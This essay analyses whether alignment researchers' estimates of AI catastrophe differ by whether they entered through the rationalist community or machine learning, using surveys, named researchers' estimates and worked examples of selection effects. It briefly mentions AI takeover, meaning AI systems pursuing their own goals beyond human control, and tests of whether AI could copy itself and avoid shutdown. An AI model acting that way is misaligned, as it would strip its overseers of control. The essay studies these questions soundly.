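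Some people who know the literature well disagree with parts of it too. Everitt and colleagues cite Eric Drexler, who has long written about advanced AI and argues that AGI need not be an agent with goals. In his view, a collection of AI tools could automate research and become superhuman without any of them making long-term plans. Bostrom and the writer Gwern reply that people will find agents too useful to resist building them, especially when companies are competing. A survey like Field's can show who has heard of these arguments, but not who has weighed them and reached a conclusion.

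It is unclear whether the knowledge or the worry came first, as with AI Impacts' split by amount of thought. Joining a programme like ERA could lead to both, if fellows learn the vocabulary while working alongside people who take the risks seriously.

The most concerned respondents knew machine learning slightly less well than the others. Many of them may have come to AI from outside the field, as some people from the rationalist community have, or they may be younger. Someone who started out working on language models may never have needed Markov random fields, and may minimise average error every day without calling it "empirical risk minimization". The academics typically had about five years of professional experience in machine learning, while the safety researchers came mostly from a programme for people entering the field. Comparing people with the same amount of experience would help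 to separate these explanations, but there were too few safety researchers to do so.

### The reading experiment

Field ran one test of cause and effect. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four texts and compared their ratings of several statements before and after reading. The texts were an excerpt from Stuart Russell about alignment, an account of the risks by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that Field calls emotional, a piece from the mainstream media, and a control. Each took less than five minutes to read.

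After reading, respondents were slightly more likely to think that researchers should be concerned and slightly less likely to think that the risks are overstated. The changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Respondents found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, but the differences between the texts were not statistically significant either.

Field thinks this may be because people have settled worldviews and find it hard to change their minds, or because they become defensive. This is hard to reconcile with his other suggestion, that sceptics mostly lack information. If that were the main problem, giving them some of the missing arguments should have changed their views at least a little. Some respondents clearly engaged with what they read and rejected it. One objected that the text extrapolated from a graph as if trends could predict the future, and added that the same reasoning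 about computer chips would imply that transistors will eventually become impossibly small.

However, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Only 87 people went on to the last part of the survey after the reading, or about 22 per text if they were evenly divided. If a person's rating typically went up or down by 0.8 points, the average changes in two groups of that size would have to differ by about half a point for chance to be an unlikely explanation. That is more than a quarter of the gap between safety researchers and academics on whether the risks are overstated. The 24 people who stopped before the last part may also have been those who liked the texts least, which would make the texts look more persuasive than they were.

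People who enter alignment also do much more than read for a few minutes. They may spend years considering the arguments, discuss them with friends and eventually take a job where most of their colleagues accept them. Even the audience at the Harvard event on AI risk had much longer than five minutes to listen. Field's experiment gives some reason to doubt that a single short text makes experts much more worried, but years on LessWrong could still have a large effect.

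## The 2026 survey of AI safety leaders and named researchers' own estimates

In a February 2026 survey, 59 people who lead or influence work on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% and a mean of 34% for the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses power before 2100. They had spent far longer on the arguments than the five minutes Field gave his respondents. The organisers did not publish a breakdown by background or type of work, so we can't tell from the survey whether the rationalists were more worried. Named researchers' estimates are more useful for this comparison because much of their career history is public. Researchers from both the rationalist community and machine learning have given estimates ranging from roughly 10% to 50% or more.

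### The summit survey

The respondents were about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. They answered the question, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The question did not specify a cause, so respondents could include risks such as an engineered pandemic. One respondent thought complete extinction would be fairly hard to cause, and put most of their probability on the indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. AI presumably accounts for most of the estimated risk in a group like this, but the survey did not measure its share.

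Answers ran from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. The commonest were between 20% and 29%, but nine people gave 70% or more. If those nine averaged 80%, the other 50 averaged about 26%:

(59 × 34.1 − 9 × 80) / 50 ≈ 25.8

A small, very worried group therefore raised the mean by several points, much as MIRI staff did in Bensinger's survey. It is unknown whether any of the nine were connected to MIRI.

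Respondents also disagreed about what "disempowerment" meant. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if AIs were in charge but kept many human values, so two people who expected that future could have given very different answers.

The only published split is by when respondents expected AGI, which the survey defined as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Those who expected it sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timing accounts for about 6% of the variation. Only 15% chose technical safety research as one of up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, well behind advocacy and policy. These choices can't replace a breakdown by occupation, since a technical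 researcher could easily think advocacy is more neglected.

### Who was invited, and who agreed to publication

The organisers warned that their sample probably leaned towards people who already thought these risks deserved attention. One critic in the discussion said the summit had selected heavily for views common around effective altruism and Constellation, and guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser accepted that there was such a selection, which seemed fair for an event about existential risk. The critic also thought the memos that attendees read beforehand had influenced the answers, but the organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading them.

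The commenter who listed MIRI's circle as a separate group also listed academic machine learning. An attendee thought about half of the five groups on that list were decently represented at the summit, but didn't say which. If MIRI's circle and academic machine learning were both underrepresented, the summit had few people from either of the groups being compared, and most survey respondents belonged to neither.

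The published results also leave out anyone who refused to have their answers published. The organisers did not report how many people refused, so we can't calculate the effect on the mean. Suppose 20 more people answered but kept their answers private. The mean for everyone would be 28% if those 20 averaged 10%, and 41% if they averaged 60%. Either could have happened, since a laboratory employee might not want to be associated with a very high estimate, and someone with an estimate of 2% might feel out of place at a summit on existential security.

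The summit median was two and a half times the 10% that machine-learning authors gave in December 2024. About three-quarters of the summit respondents gave at least 14%, so most were more worried than the typical author. Unlike the machine-learning survey's question, the summit's covered causes other than AI, which should raise the answers, but it only covered the period up to 2100, which should lower them.

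Commenters mostly compared when the two groups expected AGI. The middle half of the summit respondents gave dates between 2031 and 2036 for a 50% chance of AGI. In 2023, the middle half of machine-learning authors gave dates from about 2045 to beyond 2120 for a 50% chance of full automation. One commenter attributed the difference to the summit's more practical definition, which required automating 90% of jobs instead of all of them. Another thought it came mainly from asking different people, and a third found this plausible because someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to become an AI safety leader.

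The same filter could remove low estimates of risk. No summit respondent who agreed to publication gave less than 5%. In the 2022 forecasting tournament that Karger and colleagues ran, 5% of the specialists and experienced forecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at about one in a million or lower, even after a commenter excluded seven people who answered zero. Extinction is a narrower outcome, but that can hardly explain a difference this large.

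### Eight people and how they came to alignment

Alex Turner came to alignment through the rationalist community. He told Shapira, in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, that he searched on a whim in 2016 for the best Harry Potter fan fiction and found Yudkowsky's, which led him to LessWrong. He discovered the arguments about superintelligence in late 2017 and switched his doctorate to alignment in early 2018. A survey that recorded only his degree, his postdoctoral post at CHAI or his job at Google DeepMind would not have shown his rationalist background.

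The careers of two others suggest that they belong on the same side, though careers are weaker evidence than a personal account. Evan Hubinger worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic, where he now leads the Alignment Science team. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports that he gave his estimate on X in September 2026 in support of Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned in protest. Daniel Kokotajlo published forecasts on LessWrong before working at OpenAI, which he left in 2024. His estimate appears in *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, the Turkish newspaper Sözcü's account of an interview.

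Paul Christiano has a background in both the rationalist community and machine learning. He co-wrote a paper on logic with Yudkowsky in 2013, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Dario Amodei and others in 2016. He then helped invent a method of training language models on people's judgements while at OpenAI. He gives his estimate in a series of public lectures (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

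On the machine-learning side, Geoffrey Irving gives the most direct account. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he writes that he has spent almost a decade thinking about where AI is heading and what could go wrong, first at OpenAI, then at DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. This shows where he did the work, but he may already have read LessWrong when he started. Amodei was a machine-learning researcher before he headed Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has never been an alignment researcher in the usual sense. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) has figures for both.

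Neel Nanda is a research scientist at DeepMind, but that doesn't establish whether he came to alignment from the rationalist community or from machine learning, since Turner held the same job. Nanda's estimate comes from a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

| Researcher | Route | Estimate | Outcome and time span | Date of statement | Source |
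|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner | Rationalist, own account | 25% | "P(Doom)" | 2026 | Shapira |
| Hubinger | Rationalist, by career | More than 10% | Human extinction within ten years | September 2026 | Los Angeles Times |
| Kokotajlo | Rationalist, by career | About 70% | Catastrophe such as human extinction, on the current course | 2026 | Sözcü |
| Christiano | Mixed | About 50% | AI takeover, if developers go as fast as they can | November 2026 | Christiano |
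| Nanda | Unclear | At least 10% | Human extinction | Reported September 2026 | The Jerusalem Post |
| Irving | Machine learning, own account | About 50% | Everyone dies, depending on what people do in the next two to ten years | October 2026 | Irving |
| Amodei | Machine learning, by career | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | 2025 | Axios |
| Hinton | Machine learning, by career | 10–20% | Human extinction | Reported September 2026 | Axios |

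### Where the groups overlap

Kokotajlo gives the highest estimate, as the rationalist explanation would predict. But Irving's estimate is twice Turner's. If Turner's "doom" includes outcomes other than extinction, their estimates of extinction are even further apart.

Their reasons don't follow the usual stereotypes either. Turner told Shapira that technical alignment had gone "pretty awesome", and that Yudkowsky had been wrong on some points without admitting it. gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, records a debate between Irving and Yudkowsky at a conference in August 2026, where each stated a belief and the other held a hand high or low to show how much he disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. Yet Irving puts the chance of everyone dying at about 50%. His reasons must differ from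 Yudkowsky's, and his essay includes people's own actions, as well as AI's capabilities and goals, among the things that decide whether we survive.

Yudkowsky isn't in the table because he stated his position in that debate as a claim about difficulty, without a probability, but he clearly belongs near the top. He initially expected advanced AI to be friendly, according to the Los Angeles Times, so his belief changed greatly while his route into the field stayed the same.

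Turner moved the other way. In late 2021 he put the chance of doom at 80–85% if AGI was developed, which is higher than any estimate in the table, and he agreed with most of Yudkowsky's view. Early in 2022 he met Quintin Pope, a researcher at his university, who wrote long documents that persuaded him that alignment seemed hard partly because of confusions. His earlier figure was conditional on AGI, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 25%, but he expected AGI within a couple of decades and clearly became less worried.

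### Why the table can't give an average for each group

If we ignore that the estimates cover different outcomes, count "more than 10%" as 10%, and put Hinton at 15%, the three rationalists average 35% and the three machine-learning researchers 30%. Without Kokotajlo, the rationalist average falls to 17.5%. With Kokotajlo included and Yudkowsky added at a guessed 95%, it rises to 50%. Including or excluding one person can reverse the order of the groups, and these names are not a random sample of alignment researchers. Most of them are in the table because a journalist or podcaster found what they said worth publishing.

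Several of the figures can't be averaged. Hubinger's "more than 10%" and Nanda's "at least 10%" are lower bounds, so either man could believe 12% or 40%. Hubinger's also covers only ten years. Axios suggests that people inside a laboratory can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. Irving similarly claims no precision for his 50%, which he uses to convey that some of the most basic disagreements about AI remain unresolved.

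The same person can give several different estimates. Christiano's estimate of about 50% is for an AI takeover if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can, and he hopes the true probability is much lower because they won't. In an interview the same month, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk of takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went full speed ahead. Two months earlier, he had spoken only of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Depending on which statement they chose, a compiler could present him as one of the most worried people in the field or as someone close to Nanda and Hinton.

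Takeover and extinction can also be far apart. By takeover, Christiano means that AI systems pursuing their own goals run the world and people can't stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many would die, but his definition doesn't require it. In the discussion of the summit survey, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, put AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that a takeover would lead to literal human extinction about 25% of the time. Together these imply a chance of extinction of about 9%:

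0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.09

Someone with these beliefs would therefore rank well above Hinton in a table of takeover estimates but slightly below him in a table of extinction estimates.

The outcome in Kokotajlo's 70% estimate is also loosely defined. *The OpenAI Whistleblower*, by gcoleman86, describes it as the chance that everyone dies or that something almost as bad happens. The estimate assumes that AI development continues on its current course. Kokotajlo's organisation has published a plan for changing that course, so his estimate without that assumption could be lower.

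### The Palisade interviews

Irving, Nanda and Kokotajlo appear in a video series that Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, released in September 2026. The series features current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the Czech technology site SMARTmania, Palisade says that it approached people through its own contacts, that those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. Palisade had filmed 22 interviews and published 12.

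Over-representing safety staff is a serious problem for estimating what the typical laboratory employee believes, but it matters less for comparing alignment researchers, who work on those teams. Recruiting through contacts is a problem for both purposes, because Palisade exists to publicize how AI could escape human control, and its contacts probably include many people who share that concern. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded Palisade, was the only person in the series who had worked at Anthropic. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he concluded that there was already plenty of research on the subject and that the field needed people to explain it to the public.

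The interviews also select for researchers willing to speak on camera. Irving told Reuters that it was up to him and the rest of the field "to be direct", but a person who thinks the risk is 3% has less reason to give such an interview. Employment could also affect the answers. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her, and Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. Researchers who have lost that belief may already have left, which would make a current employer an even poorer guide to how someone came to the field.

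AI Impacts has come closer to a fair comparison by asking each researcher it interviewed for the same estimate, the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. It publishes the answers only with the researcher's permission, which leaves the same uncertainty about refusals as at the summit. Each interview opens with the researcher introducing themselves and their work, and the interviewer could also ask then how they came to alignment.

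## Self-selection and other confounds

Even if a survey recorded how every alignment researcher entered the field, the average estimates for the two routes could misrepresent the communities those researchers came from. People decide whether to enter alignment partly based on how likely they think catastrophe is, and this self-selection can shrink, hide or reverse a real gap between rationalists and machine-learning researchers. Other differences between the groups, such as when people joined and where they work, can also create a gap that the route didn't cause.

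### How selection can reverse a gap

Suppose there are 1,000 machine-learning researchers and 100 rationalists, none of whom work on alignment yet. Each puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 2%, 10% or 40%, and in both groups, people with higher estimates are more likely to go into alignment research.

| Estimate | Machine-learning researchers | Share who enter | Entrants | Rationalists | Share who enter | Entrants |
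|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 800 | 0.1% | 0.8 | 30 | 5% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 150 | 2% | 3 | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| 40% | 50 | 10% | 5 | 30 | 15% | 4.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 8.8 | 100 | | 10 |

The fractions of a person are what we would expect on average over many such groups. Before anyone enters, the machine-learning researchers average 5.1% and the rationalists 16.6%. The averages for those who enter are:

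Machine learning: (0.8 × 2 + 3 × 10 + 5 × 40) / 8.8 ≈ 26

Rationalist: (1.5 × 2 + 4 × 10 + 4.5 × 40) / 10 ≈ 22

The rationalists as a whole are more than three times as worried as the machine-learning researchers, but the rationalists who enter alignment are slightly less worried than the machine-learning researchers who do. The order reverses without anyone changing their mind, because the most worried machine-learning researchers are 100 times as likely to enter alignment as the least worried, while the most worried rationalists are only three times as likely to enter as the least worried.

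Such a difference is plausible. A machine-learning researcher who moves into alignment may have to give up successful research and explain the decision to colleagues, so perhaps only those who are very worried make the move. A rationalist may already have friends in the field and discuss it often, and might join even if they put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or even 2%.

But I made up these entry rates for illustration, and other rates give different results. In the next table, only the entry rates change. The three rates in each cell are for people who put the risk at 2%, 10% and 40%.

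| Entry rates, machine learning | Entry rates, rationalists | Machine-learning entrants' mean | Rationalist entrants' mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 2%, 10% | 5%, 10%, 15% | 26% | 22% |
| 0.1%, 2%, 10% | 5%, 10%, 25% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.1%, 2%, 10% | 0.1%, 2%, 10% | 26% | 33% |
| 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% | 5%, 10%, 15% | 8% | 22% |
| 1%, 1%, 1% | 10%, 10%, 10% | 5% | 17% |

If a quarter of the most worried rationalists enter instead of 15%, the gap disappears. If worry affects entry equally strongly in both groups, the gap is about seven points when the effect is strong and 14 when it is mild. If worry has no effect on entry, the entrants' average matches that of their population, so the gap stays at the original 11.5 points. The overall popularity of alignment within a group doesn't affect the gap, because doubling all three entry rates would double the number of entrants without changing their average.

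The rates for machine-learning researchers could well be flatter than in the first table. Some people join an alignment team because their employer has a vacancy or because they find interpretability interesting, and they may not be worried about AI catastrophe at all.

Nobody has measured how strongly worry about AI affects entry into alignment research by either route, though the machine-learning researchers who enter are clearly a small minority. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety research has the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers. AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 machine-learning authors to its December 2024 survey, so even if all 600 had come from that list, they would make up only about 3% of it. Such a small share is consistent with strong selection but doesn't prove it, since there would also be few entrants if every researcher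 had the same 1% chance of entering, however worried they were.

Selection also makes it hard to learn how the rationalist community affects people's beliefs. Suppose reading LessWrong caused the whole difference between 16.6% and 5.1% in the example. A survey of alignment researchers would then show rationalists at 22% and machine-learning entrants at 26%, and someone might conclude that LessWrong had lowered people's estimates. To avoid this mistake, surveyors would have to question people before they chose a career and then follow all of them, including those who never went into alignment.

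### The audience at Harvard

A public talk in 2026 gives some idea of how selection compares with persuasion. On 11 March, Nate Soares, MIRI's president, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for another 35 minutes, using objections gathered from colleagues and from people in AI safety. One was that language models learn from human writing and may therefore understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience then asked questions for about 13 minutes.

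About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered a survey both before and after. The two men published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They used AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment, but told people to assume that AI companies would go ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range before the event to the 60–80% range afterwards. The mean rose by much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times. Of the others, 29 chose a higher range afterwards and six chose a lower one.

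The first median calls for some caution because respondents chose from seven ranges, and the middle one was 40–60%. Anyone with no firm opinion who picked the middle would have answered about 50%. The middle option in Clarke's list was 20%.

Newcomers to the subject changed their answers most:

| How much they had heard about the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change, in points |
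|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Only two of the self-described experts changed their views, too few to say that the event made experts less worried. But the general pattern fits Field's experiment, in which short texts barely changed the views of AI experts. People who have already considered the arguments have less reason to change their minds when they hear them again.

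More surprisingly, in the answers from before the event, Kestin and Soares found no significant correlation between how much people had heard about the arguments and how high they put the risk. This may be only weak evidence against the idea that exposure to the arguments makes people worried, because everyone in the room had chosen to attend. Someone who knows little about AI is unlikely to attend a talk with that title unless they are already uneasy, whereas someone who knows the arguments well might attend out of professional interest or to object. The two groups could then give similar estimates even if, in the general population, people who knew the arguments were much more worried. A survey of alignment researchers has the same problem, since they are also self-selected.

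There are several reasons not to make too much of the rise. The respondents had just listened to a man who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, and may have felt some pressure to agree with him, although they answered anonymously. There was no second audience that heard a different talk, and nobody checked whether the change lasted until the following week. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, perhaps because they were unconvinced and left. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise for all 129 people who answered the first survey would be about four points:

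(89 × 6.4 + 40 × 0) / 129 ≈ 4.4

Still, the event moved the average by only about six points, while the audience had arrived with estimates 34 points higher than those of the machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2023. Differences between the two surveys explain some of that gap, but I would guess that the decision to attend accounts for more than six points of it, which would make self-selection a larger factor than what Soares said that evening.

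### Eight weeks of argument

If the two routes do differ, the gap might close once people from both had heard the same arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tested something like this in April and May 2023 by bringing together 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 who were sceptical (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The sceptics were nine superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, and two specialists. The concerned participants were all specialists whom Open Philanthropy staff and other effective altruists had recommended.

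The participants had eight weeks to read background material, argue online and talk on video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Between the start and the end, the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned.

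The gap therefore narrowed by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimates. The debate was only partly responsible. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, so they would presumably have lowered them without debating the sceptics.

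Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. The sceptics also expected powerful AI. They gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields, compared with 88% from the concerned group.

The groups disagreed more about what would happen next and how fast. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. The groups gave much closer estimates, 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics, of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe harm, such as a collapse in human well-being, within the next thousand years. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI would end badly was therefore about timing. The definition of existential catastrophe also made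 a difference. It covered only extinction and a collapse of population or the economy lasting at least a million years, so it excluded a prosperous world in which people had lost all control.

Rosenberg and colleagues also had the participants look for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 points to 21.5.

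Different starting assumptions lay behind this. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species, humans above all, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics tended to distrust as a way of predicting the future.

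None of this compares entry routes. Superforecasters are not machine-learning researchers, and the organisers picked people because they disagreed strongly, so the participants may have been harder to persuade than most. But the result suggests that alignment researchers who have read the same papers and worked in the same office for years could still differ greatly in their estimates. It also suggests that some of the difference may have existed before people entered the field by either route. A person who enjoys long theoretical arguments may be more likely both to start reading LessWrong and to believe in catastrophe, without LessWrong having caused the belief.

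### Year of entry and age

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that technical AI safety had the equivalent of about 300 full-time workers in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. So at least half of those working in 2025 had probably joined within the previous three years.

If more of the early entrants were rationalists, a difference between older and newer members of the field could look like a difference between routes. Suppose everyone who joined before 2022 averages 30% and everyone who joined later averages 20%, whichever way they came in. If 70% of rationalists and 30% of machine-learning entrants joined early, the rationalists would average 27% and the others 23%:

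0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 20 = 27

0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 20 = 23

A four-point gap appears even though the route into the field has no effect on estimates. If newer members were more worried, the same calculation would put the machine-learning entrants four points higher, which could hide a real gap in the other direction.

It isn't obvious which of these is more likely. People who joined when hardly anyone took the subject seriously must have had strong convictions, but they have also had longer to change their minds, as Turner did. Newer members joined after expectations about AI had shifted. Grace and colleagues report that the machine-learning authors' combined forecast for human-level AI moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in 2023, so someone who chose a career in 2021 did so in quite different circumstances from someone who chose in 2024.

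Age could be a separate confound. If researchers who come from machine learning tend to be older (many finish a doctorate first) and older people give lower estimates, the gap between the groups will overstate the effect of the route into the field. In AI Impacts' 2023 results, the most experienced researchers gave slightly lower estimates, which is weak evidence of an age effect. But if machine-learning entrants are now mostly students who switch early, age would make a real gap look smaller.

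Surveyors can control for one of these confounds by comparing people who joined in the same year, or people of the same age. They can't fully separate the effects of age, age at entry and years in the field, because a person's age is the sum of the other two.

### Employer and research agenda

Estimates differ a great deal between employers. MIRI's five respondents in Bensinger's survey gave an average of 80%. If rationalists are more likely to work at a pessimistic organisation, their average will be higher. Comparing rationalists with machine-learning entrants who have the same employer might correct for this, but it can introduce a new error.

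Suppose that rationalists who put the risk of AI catastrophe at 60% refuse to work for a company that is building AI, while those who put it at 15% are willing to. Machine-learning entrants mostly put it at 15% and take the same jobs. A survey of the company's staff would find no gap between the two groups, even though rationalists in general are more worried. A survey at an organisation that hires only pessimists would also find no gap, but both groups' estimates would be high.

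Entering the field by the rationalist route can also affect how worried people are through their choice of employer. Suppose someone discovers LessWrong, takes a job at MIRI because of it, and becomes more worried after talking to colleagues there for two years. Adjusting for employer would remove this change from the comparison, although it would not have happened without LessWrong. An estimate of the route's total effect should therefore not adjust for employer, but adjusting makes sense when comparing rationalists with non-rationalists at the same employer.

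Research agendas raise a similar difficulty. Someone who expects today's methods to fail on much more capable AI has a reason to work on theory, and someone who thinks those methods might be good enough has a reason to improve them. A researcher's estimate of catastrophe then partly determines their agenda, so comparing theorists only with other theorists would remove some of the gap the survey was meant to find.

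But research agendas can also influence estimates. Someone who spends five years trying and failing to prove that an AI will accept correction may well become more pessimistic, while someone whose interpretability tools improve every few months may become more optimistic. If rationalists are more often theorists, these effects would widen the gap between the two groups' estimates. The gap would narrow if the theoretical work went well, or if experimenters kept finding alarming behaviour in new systems.

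Rosenberg and colleagues would like to know whether trust in long theoretical arguments comes from professional training, personality or something else. If it comes from training, then training in machine learning might lead people to distrust such arguments, which would be a real effect of the route into alignment research. If it comes mostly from personality, people with different temperaments may just choose different routes.

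### Deference to colleagues

Survey answers are not independent judgements if respondents have copied one another. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that only a small fraction of the people who say when they expect advanced AI have done the work to form their own view. He worried that people were treating each other's opinions as separate evidence when most of those opinions might come from the same ten or so people. He was writing about dates, but people who defer on dates probably also defer, at least in part, on the chance of catastrophe.

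Deference widens the gap if each group follows its own leaders. Suppose 50 rationalists and 50 machine-learning entrants would all say 20% if they had to decide alone. Half the rationalists adopt the 60% of someone they admire, and their group's average rises to 40%:

(25 × 20 + 25 × 60) / 50 = 40

The resulting 20-point gap comes entirely from one person's opinion. If both groups admire the same person, deference narrows the gap instead and can make groups with quite different private views look alike.

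When respondents repeat other people's estimates, the results also look more certain than they are. If 100 answers reflect the views of only ten independent thinkers, with ten answers for each, the true margin of error is about three times as wide as the usual calculation gives. A gap between the groups that seems too large to be chance could then arise because a few influential people happen to belong to one of them.

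Following colleagues' opinions can be sensible. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence, though they couldn't rule out that people simply go along with their friends.

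Machine-learning authors may also misjudge their colleagues, as AE Studio's respondents seem to have done. Grace and colleagues report that in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, forecasts of when machines would outperform humans at every task varied enormously, yet only 10% of respondents who answered a question about it thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher. Some researchers may therefore be trying to defer to a consensus that doesn't exist.

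A survey could reduce the problem by asking researchers for both the estimate they would reach alone and the one they hold after considering others' views. If researchers from the rationalist community and those from machine learning differed only on the second, the most likely explanation would be that they listen to different people.

### People who leave

Surveys of alignment researchers exclude people who have left the field. If people leave when they become less worried, those who remain will be more worried on average than the original group was, even if the average estimate across that whole group has not risen.

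This affects the comparison if one group finds it easier to leave. Take 100 entrants from each route. After five years, half of each group have come to think the risk is 10% and the other half think it is 50%, so both groups average 30%. A machine-learning researcher who no longer sees much danger can go back to ordinary machine-learning work, and 40 of the 50 do. Rationalists may have most of their friends in the field, and only ten of their 50 go. The averages among those who stay are:

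Machine learning: (10 × 10 + 50 × 50) / 60 ≈ 43

Rationalist: (40 × 10 + 50 × 50) / 90 ≈ 32

The machine-learning entrants now seem 11 points more worried than the rationalists. But rationalists could equally leave more easily, for example if they joined the field because of the danger and had no particular interest in neural networks. In that case, the rationalists would seem more worried.

The most worried researchers also leave, as Ladish and Coxon left Anthropic. Others may conclude that research cannot succeed in time, and move to policy or give up. Surveys of current researchers can therefore miss both the most and the least worried, which may narrow the range of answers without changing the average much. Surveying former alignment researchers would help, but many are hard to find and have less reason to reply.

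### Does recruitment by persuasion undermine the estimates?

Critics of the rationalist community argue that people become alignment researchers because arguments for doom persuaded them, so their belief in doom is unsurprising and is not evidence of danger.

*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, a LessWrong post that shares another writer's essay, explains how this could happen without anyone being dishonest. People hear an unusual claim and a first round of arguments for it. Those who find the arguments weak lose interest, while those who find them promising raise objections and hear a second round in reply, and so on. How convincing an argument seems depends partly on its strength and partly on luck, so even weak arguments will persuade a few people at each stage.

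Suppose 1,000 people hear the first round of arguments and half drop out after each round. After five rounds, about 31 are left. They can truthfully say nearly everyone who heard the whole case accepts it, but only because the other 969 never heard the rest. The essay claims that most randomly chosen people would remain unpersuaded if they had to hear all the arguments, whether for Sikhism or for AI safety.

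The process can also make believers more confident than they should be. Imagine a case for doom with five steps, each of which 80% of people accept, independently of the others. Only about a third accept all five:

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

Yet 80% of people accept any given step. A believer who answers sceptics one at a time will therefore have most people on their side in every dispute, even though two-thirds of people reject the conclusion.

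This seems to describe the rationalist route well. Yudkowsky's essays are long and build on each other, and a reader who finds the early ones silly is unlikely to finish them. But machine-learning researchers go through filters too. MATS expects applicants to know the main models of AI risk already, and in the invented example above the machine-learning route selected more strongly for worry. The argument is therefore a reason to be careful with both groups' estimates, and can't by itself justify dismissing the rationalists and trusting the others.

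Defenders reply that people choose every field partly by what they believe. Few people who think volcanoes are harmless become volcanologists, but that doesn't show that volcanoes are safe. If the arguments for catastrophe were sound but long and unfamiliar, most people would still drop out before the end, and those who stayed would still agree with each other. We should expect the last 31 people to agree whether the claim is true or false, so their agreement is almost no evidence either way.

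Selection also affects sceptics, because a forecaster or machine-learning researcher who becomes very worried about AI may leave to work on the risk, which lowers the average estimate among those who remain. Critics sometimes say that alignment researchers depend on the risk for their salaries and status. This is a fair reason for caution, but people with machine-learning skills can usually earn more by building AI than by warning about it, which gives those who build it a motive to find the risk small.

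I find this reply convincing but incomplete. Showing how people came to hold a belief doesn't show that it is false. But a volcanologist who exaggerates the danger will predict eruptions that don't come, and colleagues will notice. Nobody can check an alignment researcher's estimate of a 50% chance of human extinction that way, so if selection has filled the field with people who overestimate the risk, there is much less to correct them. The same is true of any community that has selected for people who underestimate it.

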